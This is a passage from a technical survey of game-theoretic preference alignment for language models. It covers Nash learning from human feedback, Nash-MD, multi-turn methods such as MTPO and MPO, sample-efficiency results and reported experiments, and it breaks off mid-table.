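| 0.99995 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.861 |
| 0.266 | 0.340 | 0.114 | 0.317 |
| 0.0075 | 0.493 | 0.649 | 0.363 |

The joint maximum is the equilibrium where both agents almost always choose A. At the equilibrium where both almost always choose B, the potential Φ is lower than its reference value of 0.375. Neither agent gains by moving alone from there, because an agent that switches to A is almost always mismatched. The equilibrium at 0.266 is unstable because Φ rises when both agents take a small step together in either direction.

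The reference can determine which equilibrium training reaches. With uniform references, A has a higher average reward than B, so both agents move towards A. If the references choose A only 10% of the time, A's average reward is 0.10 and B's is 0.45, so agents that start at the references and follow their own gradients in small steps move towards B, where Φ is 0.479. They miss the joint maximum, which is still at A, where Φ is 0.540 even though the KL penalty is much larger than with uniform references.

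## Two competing policies, one response each

The preference objective in the previous section comes from Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which is a bandit game. Two policies each write one response to the same prompt without seeing the other's, and a preference model compares the two responses.

The preference model is a language model that reads the prompt and both responses. Developers train it on people's recorded choices by supervised learning, as they would a reward model, but without assuming that each response has its own score. Munos and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 comparisons of summaries. On held-out comparisons, the preference model agreed with people about 78% of the time at best, and the reward model about 76%. The gain is small, so the argument for NLHF rests mainly on preferences that no reward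 model can represent.

### Three groups whose preferences form a cycle

Munos and colleagues illustrate the argument with three groups of people and three responses. Group 1 prefers B to A, group 2 prefers A to C, and group 3 prefers C to B. Each group chooses at random in the other two pairs. If group 1 makes up 23.3% of the population and the other two 38.3% each, then across the whole population B beats A 62% of the time, A beats C 69% of the time, and C beats B 69% of the time.

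A reward model has to give each response a single number. If the training data compare all pairs equally often, the model ranks the responses by their average win rates against the other two, which are 54% for A, 50% for C and 46% for B. With no KL penalty, RLHF therefore produces a policy that always answers A, although B beats A in most comparisons. The Nash equilibrium gives A and B probability 0.383 each and C probability 0.233. Each response wins half the time against this mixture, so no opposing policy can win more often than that.

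The equilibrium also changes smoothly with the population. If group 1 grows from slightly smaller than the other groups to slightly larger, the RLHF policy switches from always choosing A to always choosing B, while the equilibrium stays close to one third each.

The reward model's ranking also depends on the training data. When preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted rewards reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the dataset. If the groups are equal in size and the dataset consists mostly of A and B, the reward model ranks B first, because B beats A. With mostly B and C it ranks C first, and with mostly A and C it ranks A first. A preference model estimates each pair separately, so changing the data affects the precision of its estimates but not the quantities it estimates. In practice this holds only approximately, because a real preference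 model has limited data and generalises from one pair to another.

### How good is the evidence for cycles?

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even if each person ranks the responses consistently, as in the example from Pásztor and colleagues in the previous section. It is harder to say how often this happens with real responses. Ye and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people made intransitive choices, and add that Bradley–Terry reward models usually predict only about 70% of human comparisons correctly.

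The 70% figure is weak evidence of cycles, because disagreement between people would produce it even if there were no cycles. If 70% of people prefer the better response in every pair, no model can predict individual choices more than 70% of the time. Ye and colleagues ran a more direct test by training a preference model and a reward model from Llama-3-8B on the same data. The preference model was right on 94.8% of reasoning comparisons and the reward model on 87.8%, but they were within two points of each other in the other three categories. The reasoning comparisons concern mathematics and code, where cycles are unlikely, so the preference model probably did better because it reads the two answers side by side.

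*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result that cycles are very likely under one mathematical model of preferences. How much this matters depends on how well that model describes people. Researchers could measure how often cycles occur by having many people compare the same sets of three or more responses, but none of these papers reports such a measurement.

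Another argument for NLHF doesn't depend on preference cycles. A policy with a high expected reward can still lose most comparisons, because a very large reward can raise the average a lot but can't raise the probability of winning above 1. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 2 and log 9, and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. A policy that gives the worst response two thirds of the time and the best one third of the time has an expected reward of 0.73. Always giving the middle response has an expected reward of only 0.69 but wins 50.5% of comparisons with that policy. Always giving the best response is optimal by both standards, so they conflict only when a constraint or a KL penalty keeps the policy from doing that.

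### Is a mixture fairer?

There are several reasons to doubt Munos and colleagues' belief that the mixture is better aligned with the diversity of human preferences than a single answer.

The equilibrium mixes because the preferences form a cycle, and disagreement without a cycle does not cause mixing. If 51% of people prefer A to every alternative, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives A, and the other 49% never get the response they want. The probabilities also do not follow the sizes of the groups. In the example above, group 1 is the smallest, but its favourite response, B, has probability 0.383, while C, the favourite of the larger group 3, has probability only 0.233.

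A KL penalty also makes the contrast with RLHF much smaller. The reward model in the example gives A, C and B rewards of about 0.1, 0 and −0.1. With a uniform reference and β = 0.8, the optimal RLHF policy gives these answers probabilities of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29. Its probability concentrates on one answer only as β approaches zero.

Despite these objections, no other policy beats the equilibrium more than half the time, whereas every single response in the example loses to some other response at least 62% of the time. This is a good reason to use the equilibrium when a developer must choose one policy for everyone and wants it to hold up against any rival. It is a weaker reason to call the result fair, since each user still gets one response chosen at random. If the developer knew which group a user belonged to, a policy that used this information would serve all three groups better.

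### The equilibrium with a KL penalty

With the opponent's policy fixed at π*, the payoff of a response y is P(y ≻ π*), its average probability of beating a response drawn from π*. The best response then has the familiar closed form from the first section, with this probability as the reward. At the equilibrium the best response to π* is π* itself, so

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π*) / β ) / Z.

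The policy appears on both sides, because a response's payoff depends on what the opponent tends to write. With only two responses, a and b, this dependence disappears. Write p for P(a ≻ b). Against an opponent that plays a with probability q, a wins with probability q/2 + (1−q)·p and b wins with probability q·(1−p) + (1−q)/2. The difference is p − 1/2 for every q, so

log( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = log( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + (p − 1/2) / β.

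Let p = 0.8 and β = 0.2, with equal reference probabilities. The log-odds of a are then 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so a has probability 0.82. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the same preference gives a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Dividing this gap by the same β gives log-odds of 6.93, so a has probability 0.999.

The same β is a stronger penalty when the payoff is a probability than when it is a reward, because the NLHF gap p − 1/2 is at most 0.5, while the reward gap log(p/(1−p)) grows without limit as p approaches 1.

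| P(a ≻ b) | Gap in NLHF | Gap in reward | Ratio of gaps | NLHF probability of a, β = 0.2 | RLHF probability of a, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.60 | 9.4 | 0.92 | above 0.9999 |

For p = 0.8, RLHF would need β = 0.92 to reach the same policy as NLHF at β = 0.2. No single conversion between the two β values works for every pair, because the ratio of the gaps rises from 4 when p is near 0.5 to much higher values when p is near 1.

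### Why there is only one equilibrium

An equilibrium exists because each player's objective is concave in its own policy. To see that there is only one, suppose that π and ρ both satisfy the fixed-point formula. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives, for every response,

β · log( π(y)/ρ(y) ) = P(y ≻ π) − P(y ≻ ρ) + constant.

Multiply both sides by π(y) − ρ(y) and add up over all responses. The constant drops out, because both policies sum to one. The left side becomes β·( KL(π, ρ) + KL(ρ, π) ). The right side becomes

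P(π ≻ π) − P(π ≻ ρ) − P(ρ ≻ π) + P(ρ ≻ ρ) = 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0.

Both divergences must therefore be zero, so π and ρ are the same policy. Munos and colleagues apply the same cancellation to pairs of policies, which also rules out an equilibrium in which the two players use different policies.

The proof requires a positive β. Without a penalty, the left side is always zero and there can be many equilibria. For example, if people are indifferent between two responses, every mixture of them is an equilibrium. The proof also requires opposed payoffs, because otherwise the right side may not be zero. The coordination game in the previous section had three equilibria at β = 0.1 even with KL penalties.

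### Nash-MD, step by step

Repeatedly replacing the current policy with the best response to it can fail to find the equilibrium. With three groups of equal size and a uniform reference, the equilibrium gives each response probability one third. At β = 0.05, however, each round multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium by about 1.9, so the policy spirals away.

Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, a variant of mirror descent, which penalises the distance moved at each step. Nash-MD has a step size η, and each iteration has three parts.

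1. Form an opponent m_t by mixing the current policy with the reference: m_t(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ). This is a geometric mixture, a weighted average of log-probabilities.
2. Compute each response's probability of beating the opponent, P(y ≻ m_t).
3. Raise the probability of responses that do well: π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to m_t(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ m_t) ).

This example uses the same three equal groups, with β = 0.2, η = 2.5 and a current policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. Both exponents are 0.5, so mixing the current policy with the reference gives probabilities of 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21. With this mixture as the opponent, A wins 50% of the time, B 56% and C 44%. The new policy's probabilities are 0.58, 0.24 and 0.18. Most of A's fall comes from mixing with the reference. B ends up more likely than C because the mixture still gives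 A the most probability, and B beats A.

Ordinary mirror descent differs only in the opponent, which is the current policy π_t itself. That small change matters for the proof. For Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues show that

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π*, π_t) + 2η².

Mixing in the reference shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by a factor of 1 − ηβ, and the finite size of the step adds an error of at most 2η². The remaining terms combine into 1/2 minus the penalised payoff of π* against m_t. This is never positive, because the equilibrium policy never loses the penalised game. If the step size falls over time as η = 2/(β(t+2)), the inequality leads to

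KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / ( β² · (T+1) ).

The bound applies to the final policy, so a developer does not have to store earlier policies, which is necessary with methods that converge only on average. The bound also does not depend on the number of responses or how rare they are under the reference policy. Munos and colleagues note that a related method, which uses the current policy as the opponent, converges at a speed that depends on the smallest non-zero probability in the reference policy. That probability is extremely small for long responses.

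The dependence on β is less favourable. The bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 nats after about 2,000 iterations at β = 0.2, but only after 1.25 million at β = 0.008, the value used in the experiment below.

### The summarisation experiment

For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with a policy gradient and make the mixture weight, here called λ, a free parameter. The opponent is the current policy at λ = 0, which is self-play, and the reference policy at λ = 1, where training seeks the best response to the reference. Sampling from a geometric mixture of whole responses is impractical, so they mix the two models' next-token distributions instead. This gives a somewhat different distribution, and they leave the effect of the difference to future work.

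Each policy was trained for 10,000 steps to summarise Reddit posts. Even if each step counted as a full iteration of Nash-MD, the theorem would only bound the final divergence at 12.5 nats, which is too loose to tell us much about this experiment. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then compared the summaries. Each percentage below comes from 2,000 samples, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 points.

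| Policy | Wins against the reference | Wins against RLHF | Wins against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (λ = 0) | 98.3 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.25 | 98.9 | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.375 | 98.7 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.5 | 98.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.625 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.75 | 96.5 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
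| Best response to the reference (λ = 1) | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 |
| RLHF | 99.0 | 50.0 | 51.1 |

Opponents close to the current policy clearly work better than opponents close to the reference, but it is less clear that a small λ beats self-play. As λ rises to 0.5, the win rate against RLHF goes from 48.9 to 59.8, 51.9, 56.1 and 50.1. This unevenness suggests that runs with the same settings could differ by several points. The 59.8 may also overstate the benefit of a small λ, because it is the highest of several results.

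The figures reported by Munos and colleagues suggest that the policy trained against the reference did badly because training failed to find the best response to that opponent. They suggest instead that the policy overfitted to it. But on the training preference model, with KL terms included, the policy scored 0.933 against the reference, while the policy with λ = 0.125 scored 0.986, even though this score is exactly what the first policy was trained to maximise. Training probably fell short because the policy soon won almost every comparison, after which the results carried little information about how to improve.

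The authors also warn against using the table to judge whether NLHF or RLHF is better. The two methods learned from different models, a preference model and a reward model, and the quality of those models affects the result. The values of β also differed, at 0.008 for NLHF and 0.05 for RLHF, each selected from a range. They present the experiment as a demonstration that the method can be implemented. Even so, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical survey, cites the 59.8% win rate over RLHF when it describes what NLHF offers in return for a more delicate optimisation problem.

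### A main agent and an enhancer

Nash-MD assumes the preference model is known. If it is unknown, a developer also has to decide which responses to show people. Ye and colleagues study how many comparisons are needed. They measure a policy by its gap, which is 1/2 minus its penalised payoff against its hardest opponent. The gap is zero only at the equilibrium.

Ye and colleagues first consider a fixed dataset. Their algorithm keeps every preference function that is consistent with the data and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. The gap then shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but only if the data cover comparisons between the equilibrium policy and every possible opponent. This is rarely realistic for language models. Ye and colleagues measured a divergence of 456 nats between Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B, two instruction-tuned models from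 the same family. With a divergence that large, responses from one model provide very little information about what the other would write.

In the online algorithm, the main agent plays the equilibrium of the preference model that best fits the data so far. The second policy, the enhancer, chooses responses whose comparison with the main agent's is most uncertain given that data. People compare the two policies' responses, the developer refits the preference model, and the process repeats. Only the main agent is a candidate for deployment, so the enhancer can write poor responses as long as people's comparisons of them are informative. The number of comparisons needed to reach a gap of ε grows as 1/ε².

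Searching for the most uncertain policy is too hard in practice, so Ye and colleagues sample four responses from the main agent, hold a tournament between them, and use the winner as the enhancer's response. After three rounds of training, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat one trained offline with IPO in 78% of comparisons. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, it won 17.7% of comparisons with GPT-4, against 9.4% for offline IPO and 9.3% for offline DPO. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model and IPO does not, but their scores are nearly equal, which suggests that the improvement on this benchmark came from fresh data and almost none of it from the more general preferences.

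### What the KL penalty buys in sample efficiency

The 1/ε² rate is no better than one would expect without a KL penalty. In that analysis, the penalty makes the equilibrium unique and keeps the policy near text where the preference model is accurate, but it does not reduce the number of comparisons needed.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, show that it can. They study the reward-based problem, where the number of samples falls to the order of 1/(βε) for small ε. This is because a policy's shortfall is β times its divergence from the optimum, as the first section showed, and near the optimum that divergence grows with the square of the error in the rewards. In the first section's example, with rewards 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, overestimating the gap between the rewards by 0.1 gives a shortfall of 0.00095, while overestimating it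 by 0.05 gives 0.00025, about a quarter as much. Without a penalty, the policy picks a single response, and if it picks the wrong one, the shortfall is proportional to the error.

The lower bound shows that a learner needs, up to constants, the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε² samples, so the penalty reduces the number of samples needed only when ε is below β. With β = 0.008, a developer would benefit only when aiming for a shortfall below about 0.008.

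Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, extend the faster rate to general preferences without an enhancer. They sample one response from the current estimate of the equilibrium and the other from the reference. They prove that regret, the sum of the gaps over T rounds, grows only as log T. The average gap therefore falls roughly as 1/T, compared with the 1/√T implied by Ye and colleagues' result.

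This simple scheme works because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. By the fixed-point formula, the equilibrium probability of any response is then within a factor of e^(1/β) of its probability under the reference. Sampling from the reference therefore covers every response the equilibrium can produce, though some may appear only occasionally. However, the regret bound also contains the factor e^(1/β), which is about 148 at β = 0.2 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.008 it is about 10^54, and the guarantee has no practical meaning.

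*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the speed-up comes from the penalty's curvature and is not specific to KL divergence. The paper assumes that preferences between responses depend on their features through a matrix, in a way that still allows cycles, and that the available responses cover all directions in feature space. Under these assumptions, the gap is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error for any strongly convex penalty, including KL divergence. A penalty is strongly convex if its curvature never falls below a fixed positive level.

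These results don't show that a simple training loop will find good responses by itself. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem on which a popular method, iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), fails. INPO samples responses from its current policy, obtains comparisons, and fits a mirror-descent step directly to them. If an important response is very rare under the reference, INPO may never sample it and so may never learn that it wins. The gap can stay above a constant until the number of samples is on the order of e^(1/(4β)), or about 72 billion at β = 0.01.

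Their algorithm, ENPO, adds an explorer that, much like the enhancer, looks for opponents about which there is little data. It also adds a term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. These changes remove the exponential factor. A second version, BENPO, also removes this factor and has regret of order log T, but it has to solve the estimated game exactly in each round.

| Result | Preferences | Guarantee | Growth as β shrinks |
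|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, online | General | About 1/ε² comparisons | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Bradley–Terry | About 1/ε comparisons | 1/β |
| Wu and colleagues | General | Regret of order log T | e^(1/β) |
| Lee and colleagues | Bilinear in known features | Regret of order (log T)² | 1/β |
| Nan and colleagues, ENPO | General | Regret of about √T | Polynomial in 1/β |
| Nan and colleagues, BENPO | General | Regret of order log T | 1/β |

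### Experiments published in 2026

The summarisation experiment is from early work on NLHF and used models that were small even then. Later experiments use chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Tsai and colleagues published an independent test of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) in November 2026, based on runs from 2024. In theory, DNO rewards each response by its win rate against the current policy and penalises divergence from that policy. The penalty limits each step but does not keep the model close to its starting point. In the practical version, the model generates five responses to a prompt, and GPT-4o scores them along with one of its own. The model then trains with the DPO loss on pairs of responses whose scores clearly differ.

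After three iterations, Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for offline DPO. Mistral 7B's win rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, while its average response grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. GPT-4o was the teacher, judge and opponent, which may have inflated the gains, and each configuration had only one run. Removing GPT-4o's responses from the candidates was among the changes that lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points, so part of the improvement probably comes from imitating a stronger model.

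Nan and colleagues tested DENPO, a practical version of ENPO, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with three training runs per setting. They compared it with INPO and with XPO, Xie and colleagues' reward-based exploration method. The table gives average win rates.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6 | 36.4 |
| XPO | 40.8 | 45.3 |
| INPO, default step size | 45.8 | 50.8 |
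| INPO, step size eight times larger | 26.8 | 17.7 |
| DENPO, default step size | 44.3 | 50.7 |
| DENPO, step size eight times larger | 47.9 | 55.1 |

At the default step size, DENPO did no better than INPO. It did better with large steps, where INPO did worse than the untrained model, so the best-supported finding is that DENPO is more stable. The runs with larger steps also used a smaller β, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

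Both Nash methods beat XPO, but this cannot be because they handle cycles. The training feedback came from a reward model, which gives each response one score and therefore never produces a cycle. The DNO experiment had no cycles either, because GPT-4o's scores put the responses to each prompt in a single order. So neither result can be explained by intransitive preferences, which motivated NLHF. Testing that motivation would require feedback from a preference model, or from people, on prompts where cycles are known to occur.

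## Two competing policies over several turns

The preference game in the previous section ends after each policy gives one response. For conversations with several turns, researchers set two policies against each other in two different ways and call both Markov games.

### Separate conversations and a shared conversation

In the separate game, each policy talks to its own user. Both conversations start from the same prompt, and a judge compares the transcripts. Neither policy reads or influences the other's conversation, so the opponent matters only in the judge's comparison. In the shared game, both policies write in one conversation, as two debaters or negotiators would, and each reads what the other has written.

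In the separate game, policy 1 cannot change policy 2's divergence, so the equilibrium is the same whether each agent's objective includes only its own KL penalty or both penalties with opposite signs. In the shared game, what each agent writes affects how far the other diverges, as with the leader described earlier, so this choice changes the equilibrium.

The games also differ in their occupancy measures. An occupancy measure d_h(s,a) is the probability that a policy reaches state s at turn h and takes action a there. In the separate game, the joint probability for the two conversations is a product, once the prompt x is given:

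d_h(s, a, s', a' | x) = d_h(s, a | x) · d'_h(s', a' | x),

where the primes mark policy 2. The condition on x is necessary. With two equally likely prompts, both conversations are about the first prompt half the time, but multiplying the unconditional probabilities would give a quarter.

Because of this product, the expected payoff is linear in each policy's occupancy measure. A multi-turn game therefore has the same structure as the single-response game, with occupancy measures in place of response probabilities. In the shared game there is only one transcript, and the probability that agent 2 faces a given state depends on both agents' policies.

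| | Separate game | Shared game |
|---|---|---|
| What a policy reads | Its own transcript | The common transcript |
| What determines the next state | Its own turn and its user's reply | Both policies' turns |
| Occupancy measures | Independent, given the prompt | Each depends on both policies |
| Can agent 1 change agent 2's expected KL? | No | Yes |
| Own-penalty and opposite-sign versions | Same equilibria | Different equilibria in general |

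Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, point out that most work on Markov games assumes a state that both players see. If a developer applied such a method to the separate game by treating the pair of transcripts as the state, the resulting policy could need to read its opponent's transcript, but a deployed assistant has no opponent.

### One comparison at the end

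Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, study the separate game with a single comparison of finished conversations. They use a contextual MDP, an MDP whose starting information, called the context, varies between episodes. Here the context is the prompt, the state s_h is the conversation up to turn h, and the action y_h is everything the agent writes in that turn. The user's reply then determines the next state. After H turns, a preference model compares two final states that share a context.

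The preference objective has KL penalties of opposite sign for the two agents, as it does for single responses, but each KL divergence is now between distributions over whole conversations. By the chain rule, each divergence equals the expected sum of the divergences at that agent's own turns.

Shani and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Existence follows from a minimax theorem. For uniqueness, they show that their algorithm produces a sequence of policies that converges to every equilibrium, and a sequence cannot converge to two different policies. The argument covers every state an equilibrium can reach, because all equilibria reach exactly the states that the reference policy can reach.

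To choose a turn in the middle of a conversation, the agent needs to know how that turn affects the final comparison. For an agent that follows π against an opponent π', the preference-based Q-function is

Q(s_h, y_h) = E( P(s_{H+1} ≻ π') − β · Σ_{k≥h} KL(π(·|s_k), π_ref(·|s_k)) ),

where E averages over the rest of the agent's conversation. The penalty for turn h itself is the same whatever the agent writes there, so only the later penalties influence the choice.

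The opponent in this formula starts from the prompt, not from s_h. Suppose a conversation has gone badly. A safe continuation would bring its quality to 2, while a gamble would bring it to 6 with probability 0.3 and to 0 otherwise. The judge always picks the better conversation, and the opponent's conversations have quality 5. The safe continuation beats the gamble 70% of the time in a direct comparison, but it never beats the opponent's conversations, while the gamble beats them 30% of the time. The Q-function therefore gives the gamble a higher value, which is correct if the aim is to win the whole game.

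The algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), updates every state separately:

π_{t+1}(y|s) is proportional to π_ref(y|s)^(ηβ) · π_t(y|s)^(1−ηβ) · exp( η · Q_t(s,y) ).

Q_t is the Q-function of the current policy against itself, and η is the step size. Nash-MD starts from the same mixture of current policy and reference, but also uses that mixture as the opponent, as does a variant called MTPO-τ. Updating the policy at each state separately is enough because the total gain from changing a policy is a sum of gains at the states it visits.

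Suppose a user asks how long the train to Cambridge takes, and is equally likely to mean Cambridge in England or in Massachusetts. The assistant can assume England and answer at once, or ask which city the user means. If it asks, it gives the right answer in its second turn. If it guesses wrong, it has to use that turn to correct itself. Judges always prefer the conversation with the question to one with a wrong guess, and split evenly when the guess was right. Asking therefore wins 75% of final comparisons.

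With β = 0.2, a reference policy that asks half the time, and fixed second turns, the equilibrium probability of asking is 0.78. If the current policy asks 20% of the time and η = 2.5, one MTPO update raises the probability to 0.48 and the next raises it to 0.64. Each update halves the log-odds distance to the equilibrium.

In general, the guarantee for MTPO is

KL(π*, π_t) ≤ 32 · H · M² / ( β² · (t+1) ),

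where M bounds the size of the Q-functions. It applies to the latest policy, with no averaging over iterations. However, M can be as large as 4βH·log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest non-zero probability that the reference gives to any turn. For ten turns of 100 tokens, with the rarest tokens at a probability of 0.00005, log(1/p_min) is about 1,000. The bound then falls below 1 nat only after some 500 billion updates. The theorem also assumes exact Q-functions. It shows that the update leads to the right place, but says little about how quickly a language model would get there.

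For language models, Shani and colleagues sample two conversations per prompt from the current policy and compare them with a preference model trained beforehand. A second network estimates the value of each state once per turn, not per token. The policy loss combines a policy gradient with the KL divergence at the current state. Because the Q-function subtracts later penalties, the loss at each turn also accounts for the later divergence that the turn leads to, which a loss with only separate per-state penalties would miss.

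### The teacher and the car dealer

Shani and colleagues built an environment called Education Dialogue, in which the agent is a teacher and the simulated user is a student. The student prefers a particular way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities, which the teacher does not know at the start. The researchers used Google's Gemini Ultra model to generate example conversations and fine-tuned smaller T5 models on them to play the two roles. They then had Gemini Ultra compare pairs of conversations using written criteria for good teaching, and trained the reward and preference models on these judgements.

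The baselines test whether feedback on single turns works as well as feedback on whole conversations. For the "reward" baselines, a judge compared two replies to the same turn by their likely effect on the conversation. For the "value" baselines, the researchers continued the conversation to the end from each reply and compared the results. They trained one policy with RLHF and one with Nash-MD on each type of feedback. Multi-turn RLHF uses the same optimiser as MTPO but maximises a Bradley–Terry reward for the whole conversation.

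The table gives win rates in percent for models with 770 million parameters. A prompted Flan-T5 XL model compared 1,600 conversations for each pair of policies, and each figure is an average over three training runs per method.

| Method | Against the supervised model | Against multi-turn RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, single-turn reward | 83.6 | 39.9 |
| Nash-MD, single-turn reward | 65.3 | 32.8 |
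| RLHF, single-turn value | 80.3 | 40.8 |
| Nash-MD, single-turn value | 67.6 | 45.0 |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 78.8 | 50.0 |
| MTPO | 90.9 | 56.7 |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7 | 58.8 |

All three multi-turn methods beat all four single-turn baselines in direct comparison. The value baselines are the harder test because their labels already reflect how conversations end. Shani and colleagues suggest that these labels went out of date as the policy changed, and that comparing two replies to the same turn misses better conversations that would have gone another way. They think MTPO-τ did better than MTPO because the mixture is more random, so the two sampled conversations differ more and comparing them is more informative.

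Multi-turn RLHF beats the supervised model less often than single-turn RLHF with reward labels does, but it beats that single-turn policy in 60% of their comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the win rates against the supervised model would predict only 42%. The preferences in this environment therefore do not fit a single score per policy, although the full results put all eight policies in one consistent order, without cycles.

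The researchers repeated the main comparisons with Gemini Ultra as the judge. MTPO-τ beat multi-turn RLHF 71% of the time with 770-million-parameter models and 86% with 3-billion-parameter models. Gemini Ultra had also supplied the training labels, so these figures measure how well each method optimised that model's preferences and are not evidence about human students or judges.

In the second environment, Car Dealer, the agent tries to sell a car for as much as possible, so there is a true reward to compare against. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to generate preferences from the sale prices. The table gives the average price-based reward over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

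| Training signal | Method | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The true price | Policy gradient | 58.4 ± 0.3 |
| True preferences between conversations | MTPO | 57.1 ± 0.2 |
| A reward model learned from preferences | Multi-turn RLHF | 53.2 ± 0.3 |
| A preference model learned from preferences | MTPO | 58.6 ± 0.3 |

MTPO scored close to the policy gradient, although its only feedback was which conversation was better. But it scored higher with a learned preference model than with the true preferences, which suggests that gaps of a point or so reflect details of the training set-up. The gap between MTPO and multi-turn RLHF is larger, even though the Bradley–Terry assumption holds exactly in that environment. Shani and colleagues suggest that preference models may generalise better than reward models. If so, the same advantage could explain part of MTPO's lead in Education Dialogue, which would make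 that lead weaker evidence for the game formulation.

### A comparison at every turn

Wu, Viano and colleagues also study the separate game, but their judge compares the two conversations after every turn. The objective adds up the results:

max over π, min over π', of E Σ_h P( [s_h, a_h] ≻ [s'_h, a'_h] ).

Here [s_h, a_h] is policy 1's conversation up to and including turn h. A turn can also be a reasoning step or a single token. The two policies' payoffs always add up to H, so the game is constant-sum. The objective has no KL penalty relative to a fixed reference policy. Training starts from the reference policy and a divergence term limits each update, but the final policy can still end up far from it.

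The value functions take a state from each conversation:

Q_h(s, a, s', a') = P( [s, a] ≻ [s', a'] ) + E V_{h+1}(next s, next s')

V_h(s, s') = E Q_h(s, a, s', a').

The first average is over the two users' replies, and the second is over the two policies' actions. In the train example, suppose that judges who see only the first turn prefer answering over asking 80% of the time. Then Q for asking against answering is 0.20 + 0.75 = 0.95, slightly below 1, the value for a tie over two turns.

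Multi-step Preference Optimization (MPO) multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ), with Q averaged over the opponent's states and actions at the same turn, and rescales. The opponent is the current policy. Wu, Viano and colleagues prove that after

T = 16 · H⁴ · log(1/π_min) / ε²

updates, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating from an averaged policy. Here π_min is a lower bound on the reference's action probabilities. The averaged policy is the one whose occupancy measure is the mean of those met during training.

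The optimistic version, OMPO, needs on the order of 1/ε updates. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies its bound by 10, compared with 100 for MPO. The full OMPO bound is 10 · H · log(1/d_min) / (ηε), where d_min is the smallest value of the reference policy's occupancy measure, so it too depends on how rare the rarest behaviour is. OMPO works directly on occupancy measures and tries to anticipate the opponent by extrapolating from recent results. If an action won 60% of the time against the previous opponent and 55% against the current one, MPO uses 55%, while OMPO uses 2 · 0.55 − 0.60 = 50%. This helps in games with cycles, where plain updates keep responding to a policy the opponent no longer uses.

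In exact computations on ten random gridworlds, OMPO came very close to equilibrium in 100 updates, while MPO needed about 2,000. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* reports the same kind of improvement for single responses, from a duality gap of order 1/√T to order 1/T. The 2026 journal version of Wu, Viano and colleagues' paper presents OMPO as its method and keeps the 1/ε result.

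The version for language models takes two shortcuts. The two answers being compared continue the same conversation, so the opponent no longer has a separate transcript. The estimate of Q also includes only the comparison at the current turn. When the estimate included the rest of the conversation as well, MPO's win rate against the base model was slightly higher for two iterations and about the same after three. Using only the current turn may be enough when an answer has little effect on what follows, but it removes the planning that the Q-function was supposed to provide.

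In the dialogue experiment of the 2025 version, the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a small preference model as judge. GPT-4o mini then rated each round of the conversations in the MT-bench-101 benchmark from 1 to 10. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 6.22 before this training. One of the baselines, SPPO, is a self-play method that trains on win rates.

| Method | What the judge compared in training | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
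|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Whole conversations | 6.36 | 6.33 | 5.39 |
| SPPO | Whole conversations | 6.48 | 6.54 | 6.58 |
| Step-DPO | Each turn | 6.43 | 6.55 | 6.44 |
| MPO | Each turn | 6.63 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| OMPO | Each turn | As MPO | 6.74 | 6.78 |

For mathematics, they trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on about 10,800 problems, with each reasoning step as an action. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

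| Method | Source of feedback | GSM8K | MATH |
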